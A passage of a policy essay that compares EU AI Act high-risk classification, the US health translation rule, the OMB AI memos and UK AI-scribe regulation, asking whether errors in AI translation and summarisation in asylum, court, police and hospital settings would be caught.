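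Several tools that work together count as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Otherwise a company could split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. In one of the Commission's border examples, two tools are high-risk together although neither is alone. One uses AI to calculate how often travellers on each route overstay, and the other, which contains no AI, applies those rates to named passengers.

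The same principle could matter a great deal for translation. The draft exempts a tool that translates interview transcripts. It also exempts a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's current and earlier statements, as long as it doesn't comment on them. Suppose an asylum office connects the two tools and the translation changes "I" to "we" in one statement. The comparison tool will correctly highlight a difference that the translation tool created, and the officer may take it as a sign of lying. An authority should probably treat the two tools as one high-risk system.

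If the office bought only the translation tool and the officer compared the statements herself, the translation could remain exempt, even though the same mistranslated pronoun would put the applicant in the same danger.

### Police and courts

Most AI translation used by the police needs no exemption because Annex III does not cover it. Point 6(c) covers AI that evaluates how reliable evidence is in a criminal investigation or prosecution. The European Commission excludes translation, transcription, indexing and the detection of duplicate files from this point because these tools process evidence without evaluating its reliability.

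This describes the task accurately. But a detective who can't read the original has to judge the evidence from the translation, so the software can affect the evaluation of the evidence without carrying it out. If "I had not seen the man before" loses its "not", the witness's statement will conflict with other evidence, and the detective may decide that the witness is unreliable.

The European Commission is more cautious about courts. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. It does not cover software that transcribes hearings. The Commission acknowledges that transcription mistakes can affect people's fundamental rights, but does not think this is enough to make the system high-risk. It adds that the answer "could be different" if AI then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments.

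| Task | Asylum office | Police | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing what people say | Exempt as preparatory | Outside Annex III | Outside Annex III |
| Translating it | Exempt as preparatory | Outside Annex III | No example |
| Summarising it | Exempt if neutral | No example | Possibly high-risk |

The last row is hard to justify. A summary of a court hearing may be high-risk because it selects what the judge will notice, and a summary of an asylum interview does the same for the caseworker. A judge will often have heard the witness in person and have lawyers on both sides to point out what the summary left out, while an asylum caseworker may have neither advantage. The distinction may exist because the court example concerns "key arguments", which take more legal judgement to pick out than facts do.

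The rules on courts may also cover some reports by social workers. The European Commission considers that court-appointed experts, including social services, can act on the court's behalf when they write a report on its instructions. An AI tool intended for drafting such reports could therefore be high-risk. The parties' lawyers and any experts the parties hire do not count as acting on the court's behalf.

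In one of the court examples, software compares a judge's draft decision with the case file and lists factual points that the judge seems not to have addressed. This can be exempt as an improvement to finished human work, provided that the software does not suggest how to resolve those points. An asylum office might be able to use a similar tool to check a draft decision for omissions against the full interview. The check would come after the caseworker had done the thinking, and any false alarm would take only a few minutes to deal with.

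### General-purpose tools

A chatbot or translation app can process many kinds of text, including asylum documents, even if its provider never mentioned asylum. If a system's risk tier depends on what its provider says it is for, a company could seemingly avoid the high-risk rules by not mentioning high-risk uses.

The European Commission closes much of this gap. If a provider presents a system as useful for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies especially where they are feasible and easy to foresee, as they are for a good translation app. Excluding them in the terms of service is also not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them.

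Taken literally, this would cover many ordinary products. A company that sells a translation app for every purpose would have to clearly exclude asylum work, meet the high-risk duties, or claim the exemption for preparatory tasks. Many would presumably exclude asylum work, since that costs least. The exclusion protects the company but not an applicant whose caseworker uses the app anyway.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. For example, an asylum office that adopted a general chatbot to assess whether applicants were telling the truth would take on these duties.

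Article 25 may not work for translation. It applies only if the new use makes the system high-risk, and translating a transcript for an asylum file can be exempt. The office would then not become a provider, and the original company would have no reason to document an exemption for a use it had forbidden. On this reading, an asylum office could use an ordinary chatbot to translate transcripts without anybody recording why it was safe to treat that use as low-risk.

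The legal position is even less clear if one officer pastes a statement into an app on her own initiative. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and her use could be the latter. A single officer probably does not change a product's intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of these questions.

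### What an exempt provider still has to do

The provider decides for itself whether a system is exempt. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market or into use, and register the system in an EU database. The assessment must state the system's purpose and explain why Annex III covers it, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. Regulators can ask to see the assessment at any time. The European Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to check the database for any exemption the provider has claimed.

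None of these items requires the provider to test the system. A company could complete the assessment for an interview summariser by stating that it produces neutral summaries and gives no recommendations. The draft doesn't call for evidence that the summaries are neutral, though a careful regulator might ask for it. A company could report error rates for additions and omissions, and the languages tested, in half a page.

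Even these light duties apply only to systems that fall under Annex III and then qualify for the exemption. A police translation tool outside Annex III needs no assessment of this kind.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can investigate a system that they think a provider has put in the wrong tier. They can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them. An authority would need a reason to investigate a summariser, and applicants are unlikely to complain about a summary they have never seen. It would also need transcripts and summaries to compare.

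### The case for the exemption

The European Commission defends the exemptions mainly on grounds of proportionality. Annex III covers whole areas of public life, and much of the software used in them does routine work. Without exemptions, a tool that spots duplicate attachments in visa files could face the same duties as one that scores applicants for risk. Meeting high-risk duties takes money and time, and an asylum office with a long queue might go without useful software to avoid them.

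Predictability is another reason. The list of uses is exhaustive, and so are the four conditions. A provider whose system meets one of the conditions doesn't have to separately assess how dangerous the system is. The provider can therefore work out the tier in advance, and the answer should be the same in every EU country.

Both reasons are good ones for filing and indexing software, but they are weaker for summaries. Predictability depends on conditions that a company can check. A company can easily check whether its software deletes documents, but it can find out whether its summaries are neutral only by testing them, which the exemption does not require. The Commission accepts that a system may meet one of the conditions "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". Those risks are small for a duplicate detector, but an interview summary that leaves out a threat could help to send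 someone back to the people she fled.

Another objection is that providers have an interest in finding their own systems exempt. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that campaign groups have made a similar complaint about the Act's rules for the most advanced AI models. In an open letter to EU leaders, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The letter does not discuss translation or asylum, but the exemption is also weakened by its reliance on companies' own declarations.

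The most direct reply to the idea that summarising is preparation comes from the legal opinion on the Home Office's tools, which distinguishes writing new text from sorting evidence. EU law could take account of this by keeping the exemption for sorting and indexing as it is, and making the exemption for translations and summaries depend on published test results.

### The delay to December 2027

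The high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of June. The rules for AI in regulated products will follow in August 2028.

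Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

According to the European Commission, the transitional rules mostly exempt high-risk systems placed on the market before the duties start, until their design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

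From December 2027, certain organisations will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until January 2027. An asylum office with an exempt summariser would not have to fill it in. This is a pity, because the form would be a natural place to ask what happens to an applicant when the summary is wrong.

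The guidelines are also late. The Commission had a legal deadline of 2 February 2026 to publish them, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026, so the examples for asylum summaries could still change.

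## Rules that follow the setting, tested against the cases

Some rules impose duties based on where people use a translation or summary, rather than exempting translation and summarisation as tasks. A US health regulation does this for hospitals, and a US budget office memo does it for federal agencies. NHS England did something similar for AI scribes in 2025, but the UK's medical device regulator reversed an important part of its approach in July 2026.

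### The US health rule on machine translation

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, including discrimination based on national origin. One regulation under it covers patients who speak little English. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online copy, gives the text in force in July 2026. If a provider uses machine translation, a "qualified human translator" must review it in any of three situations:

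- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

"Hold the kidney medicine" meets at least the first two conditions and arguably the third, because "hold" has a special meaning in hospitals.

A translator must read the English original to judge a translation's accuracy, though the regulation doesn't explicitly require it. In explaining an earlier version, the US Department of Health and Human Services wanted a translator who "reviewed the translation for accuracy and edited it as needed", Slator reported. This is more specific than most promises of human review because the reviewer must have the skill to find errors.

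The department proposed the current requirement after a review of studies that had found unacceptably high error rates, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. The regulation treats all languages alike, but that reason is weaker now for Spanish, which good language models translate about as well as professionals do. It was still a good reason for Somali in the Seattle study, where 92% of machine-translated sections contained an error that could affect care.

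The review need not take long. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, linguists took an average of seven minutes to edit a machine translation. But most emergency patients who need a professional interpreter don't get one, and a hospital that can't find an interpreter may not find a translator either. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) warns that patients can suffer lasting injury or die without a qualified interpreter.

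The department must give substantial weight to how important the particular communication was to the patient when it judges whether a provider has complied. This rule would help someone sent home with the wrong instructions about her kidney medicine, but only if she discovered the mistake and complained.

The government has been encouraging machine translation elsewhere. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that an executive order or agency memo cannot change the Section 1557 regulations.

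### The budget office's memos on federal AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget set duties for federal agencies in memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It used separate labels for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, as the Federation of American Scientists explains, and presumed that some official translation affected rights.

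The Trump administration replaced it in 2025 with M-25-21, which has a single "high-impact" label. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The new memo still presumes that translation is high-impact when the responses are legally binding, or when the interaction directly informs an agency's decision or action. An asylum interview conducted through a translation app clearly meets the second condition.

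Before an agency uses a high-impact tool, it must test the tool under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. Someone who didn't help develop the tool must review the assessment. The agency must also train staff, monitor the results and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to document that they were following these practices, and they must stop using any tool that doesn't comply.

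None of these duties requires anyone to compare a particular applicant's statement with its translation. An agency could test a tool, find serious errors in one in fifty Pashto statements, record the risk and accept it. An appeal helps only an applicant who knows, or can find out, that the translation was wrong.

The label also depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. An official could argue that the applicant's testimony is the basis and the software only conveys it. The memo partly covers this case, because its definition of risk includes AI that merely informs a decision, and human oversight doesn't rule out the high-impact label. But an agency official can declare in writing that a presumed high-impact tool does not meet the definition, and the Department of Homeland Security has used this procedure heavily. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive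 duties, and small, short pilots are exempt. Agencies must publish a summary of each declaration and waiver, so outsiders can at least see the reasons.

The memo's list of presumed high-impact uses includes translation but not summarising. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies collectively report some common tools, including those that transcribe or summarise virtual meetings or interviews, in their public inventories. A tool that summarises asylum interviews could still be high-impact under the general definition, but someone at the agency would have to recognise that it was more than an ordinary office tool.

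In 2025 the Justice Department encouraged other agencies to consider "responsible use" of AI translation, partly to cut costs. Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* reports that the department also suggested adding a disclaimer to translated material, stating that the English version is authoritative. Such a disclaimer may protect the agency, but it doesn't help people who can't read English.

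The Justice Department did not comment when a reporter asked how agencies should reduce the risks, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). Michael Boyce, a former head of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, told the reporter that agencies shouldn't just switch on a tool and assume its translations are perfect, but that refusing to use a tool that could improve access carries risks too. A federal guide, *Introduction to translation technology*, suggests using one machine translation service to get the gist of a text or as a starting point for a human-quality translation.

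### How AI scribes stopped being medical devices

Under NHS England's original guidance of April 2025, a scribe that only transcribed was probably not a medical device, but one that also summarised probably was (HTN, *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*, 2025). In June, NHS England tightened this by requiring any scribe that summarised consultations to have at least Class I status, the lowest category of medical device. The organisation or clinician using a non-compliant scribe would be liable, according to a summary by SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs.

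Few companies seem to have complied. In its June notice, quoted in The Medical Republic's *NHS drops ‘medical device’ bomb on AI scribes in UK*, NHS England complained that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used", some as free trials. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 scribes in November 2025. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I status, and the researchers could confirm only six of those on the regulator's register. Some of the 118 were not available in the UK, so the share that complied may have been higher among the scribes NHS staff used.

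The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), took a different view in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, guidance it issued on 29 July 2026. Under this guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, drafts discharge summaries, or suggests codes for conditions that people explicitly mentioned. It becomes a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests by itself.

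Under medical device law, whether a product is a device depends on the purpose its manufacturer claims for it. Use in a hospital is not enough. In one of the MHRA's examples, an AI scribe is a device solely because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". An identical scribe sold without that claim would not be a device, even though it would make the same mistakes.

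The Royal College of Physicians objects to this in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. It argues that scribes select what is important enough to include, and that responsibility for their errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. The college is right that summarising involves this kind of selection. But the MHRA was interpreting regulations from 2002 that define a device by purposes such as diagnosis and treatment, and a plain record of a conversation doesn't obviously have such a purpose. The college's argument is therefore better as a reason to change the law than as an interpretation of the current one.

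techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the clarity. Patients may also have lost less protection than the change suggests. A manufacturer needs outside certification only for Class IIa devices and above, so Class I companies vouch for themselves. Annie, the tool that gave a healthy man diabetes, was a Class I device.

NHS England still has rules that follow the setting. Under its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, clinical safety requirements apply to every digital product in the NHS, whether or not it is a medical device. Hospitals must keep a log of hazards and monitor accuracy, including by auditing records. Staff must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. The guidance suggests asking suppliers whether users can see the transcript, which is weaker than telling clinicians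 to check the note against the transcript.

*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, makes hospital boards responsible for checking that these arrangements exist. There is also a national register of suppliers, but they certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

Error reporting is poor. The MHRA received only five reports about scribes through its "yellow card" system in the year to May 2026, according to a summary of a report by HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers. The reporting website recognised only three of the 23 registered suppliers until the magazine asked about the others. Medical device manufacturers have a legal duty to report serious incidents, but that duty no longer covers a scribe that only summarises.

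Investigators at England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) also doubt that hospitals can reliably recognise and report AI incidents. They have begun an investigation, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, and expect to publish their findings in summer 2027. In September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published recommendations for a new framework. The government has not yet said which recommendations it will adopt.

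### The cases under both kinds of rule

The table applies both approaches to the cases. A rule based on task puts translation, summarising and drafting in a low tier, while a rule based on setting puts them in a high tier if someone's liberty, safety, care or asylum claim depends on the output. The last two columns apply the duties in the most relevant rule above, even where it has no legal force, or the reviews already in place.

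| Case | Tier by task | Tier by setting | Duties tested | Would they have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan statement: "I" became "we" | Low | High | Federal memo: testing, monitoring, training | Probably not, because nobody has to compare her statement with the Pashto |
| Home Office interview summaries | Low | High | The same | They would show the failure rate but leave most bad summaries in use |
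| Kansas request to search a car | Low | High | The same | Probably, if testing included the question officers ask most |
| Victorian court report: the doll | Low | High | Review by the worker and manager | No, both approved it |
| Utah police report: the frog | Low | High | Review by the officer | Yes, but perhaps not a believable line from a film |
| Kidney medicine: "hold" became "keep taking" | Low | High | Health rule: review by a translator | Almost certainly |
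| London record: false diabetes | Low | High | Class I status and staff review | No, the reviewer noticed but saved the wrong version |
| Scribe dropped "null" before "demyelination" | Low | High | Review by the clinician | Apparently not |

Moving every case from low to high would change little by itself. The kidney instruction has the best result because the duty requires someone who reads both languages to check that particular text. The federal duties apply to the tool as a whole, so they suit a sentence that officers use hundreds of times better than a unique account of persecution. Review by the author or signatory failed in Victoria. It worked in London, but someone then undid the result by pressing the wrong button.

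A setting rule can also miss translations that come from outside the institution. The federal memo doesn't bind state troopers, and neither the memo nor the health rule applies to an app on an applicant's or patient's own phone. The Afghan woman may have had her statement translated before any official saw it.

Asylum authorities could avoid this problem by putting the duty on the official who relies on the translation. Before holding a discrepancy against an applicant, the official would have to get someone who reads the original language to compare the disputed passages. This check would probably have caught the mistaken "we", whoever chose the software. It would also cost much less than checking every statement, because it would be needed only when a discrepancy could count against someone. But it would not help an applicant whose translation left out her best evidence without creating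 a contradiction.

### The same tool on menus and asylum statements

A simple calculation shows why the setting matters even when the software performs equally well everywhere. The expected cost of undetected errors is

$$H = N \times e \times m \times c$$

Here *N* is the number of documents, *e* is the share with a serious error, *m* is the share of those errors that nobody notices, and *c* is the average harm an unnoticed error causes. All the numbers below are invented.

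| | Restaurant menus | Asylum statements |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Documents with a serious error (2%) | 20 | 20 |
| Share of errors nobody notices | 50% | 95% |
| Unnoticed errors | 10 | 19 |
| Average cost of each | $10 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $100 | $380,000 |

An officer who reads only English is unlikely to notice that "I" has become "we", whereas a diner who gets the wrong dish can complain. The $20,000 estimate is based on the assumption that one unnoticed error in ten leads to a wrongful refusal, costing $200,000 in appeals, detention and danger to the applicant. The true cost of sending someone back to her persecutors could be far higher.

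Suppose a translator charges $60 to compare each document with its original and catches four-fifths of the errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Checking the asylum statements would cost $60,000 and prevent $304,000 of harm, while checking the menus would cost the same and prevent $80. A signature from an officer who can't read the original would barely change the 95%.

The check is worth paying for when

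$$e \times (m_0 - m_1) \times c > k$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the shares of errors missed without and with the check, and *k* is the price of checking one document. With these numbers, checking asylum statements pays for itself as long as more than about 0.4% of them contain a serious error. A much better tool could therefore make routine checking poor value. But if a wrongful refusal cost ten times as much, the threshold would fall to about 0.04%, and an authority would need a very large test in each language to show that its tool was that good.

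### Cost, delay and unclear boundaries

The calculation leaves out other uses for the $60,000, such as paying for more interpreters, which might help applicants more than checking their written statements. Authorities can reduce the cost by checking only names, dates, negations and the passages that a decision relies on, but they would then miss some errors elsewhere.

Delay can be a more serious problem than cost. A patient ready to leave an emergency department at 2 a.m. can't wait days for a translator. The health rule requires language help to be both accurate and timely, and these requirements can conflict. In an emergency, the rule lets an accompanying adult interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives to confirm or add to what they said. It has no similar exception for machine translation of critical text.

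Regulators could add one. The hospital would give the patient the machine translation alongside the English, have an interpreter go through the urgent instructions with her by phone, and have a translator check the translation the next day. She would still face some risk overnight, but probably less than if she went home with only the English. The hospital would also need a reliable way to contact her if the translator found a mistake.

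Another objection is that settings have unclear boundaries. An asylum office also sends out parking directions, and someone could die if a translated menu omits "contains peanuts". Washington, DC, partly deals with this by looking at the document as well as the institution, though some cases would still be hard to classify. According to the D.C. Office of Human Rights' *Best Practices for Language Access* (2025), the city's language access law requires translation of "vital documents", which inform people about matters such as their rights or eligibility.

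Rules based on task or purpose have the same difficulty. The MHRA needed nine examples to explain when a scribe is a device, and in two of them the software is identical. The public also seems to care about the setting. In its 2026 poll, Healthwatch England found that 48% of respondents were comfortable with an AI scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% were if they were discussing domestic abuse, although the scribe does the same thing in both appointments. The poll measured comfort rather than danger, and privacy probably explains much of the difference.

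### Staff who turn to their own apps

Strict rules can also push staff towards unapproved tools. NHS England found non-compliant AI scribes in wide use after it published its first guidance. If the approved tool requires an hour of forms and a free app takes ten seconds, a tired nurse may choose the app. The hospital would then have no record of the translation and no way to measure its errors.

This is a good reason not to make approved tools slow or hard to get, but it doesn't show that light rules prevent unofficial use. In Victoria, nearly 900 child protection department staff opened ChatGPT when the department had no specific rules on its use. Hospitals can make compliance easier by providing an approved app and a phone number for a translator. They can also apply the duty to the patient's record, so that anyone who files a critical translation must include the original and the name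 of whoever compared the two. That would apply even if the nurse had used her own phone, though she could still break the rule by handing over the sheet and recording nothing.

### Adding the question of who can check

Rules could take account of the task, the setting and whether anyone can check the output. The task determines what can go wrong, such as an omission in a summary or a lost negation in a translation, and the setting determines how much harm the error could do. Whether anyone can check the output determines what kind of review would help.

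| | Little depends on the output | Liberty, safety, care or an asylum claim depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The person relying on it can read the source | No special duty | Keep the source and compare the important facts before acting |
| Only someone else can read the source | Label it as AI output | A qualified person compares it with the source |
| Nobody can consult the source | Label it as AI output | Do not treat it as reliable evidence without other support |

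Under this rule, a translator would check the kidney instructions, and a caseworker would compare the summary of an English asylum interview with the transcript. A social worker whose recording had disappeared could keep the AI-written note, but a court would not treat it as proof of what a parent said. Menus would mostly need no safeguards, though the peanut warning belongs in the right-hand column.

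Existing rules contain parts of this approach. The health rule requires someone with the right skill, and the MHRA, in leaving summarising scribes outside device law, assumes that a clinician will review the text. The missing part is evidence that the reviewer can do the job in the time available. In Biro's experiment, doctors could read everything they needed and still missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Healthwatch England wants national standards to require staff to check AI summaries and to specify how.

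An institution could test its reviewers by putting known errors, including omissions, into practice documents and counting how many they catch under their normal workload. If reviewers caught only a third, the institution would need to give them more time, better software or a second reader. It could also publish the result, because applicants and patients would learn more from it than from a promise of human review.

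The rule would still have failed in London, where the reviewer recognised the mistake but then saved the wrong version. Preventing that would have required a safeguard after the review, in the software or at the practice.
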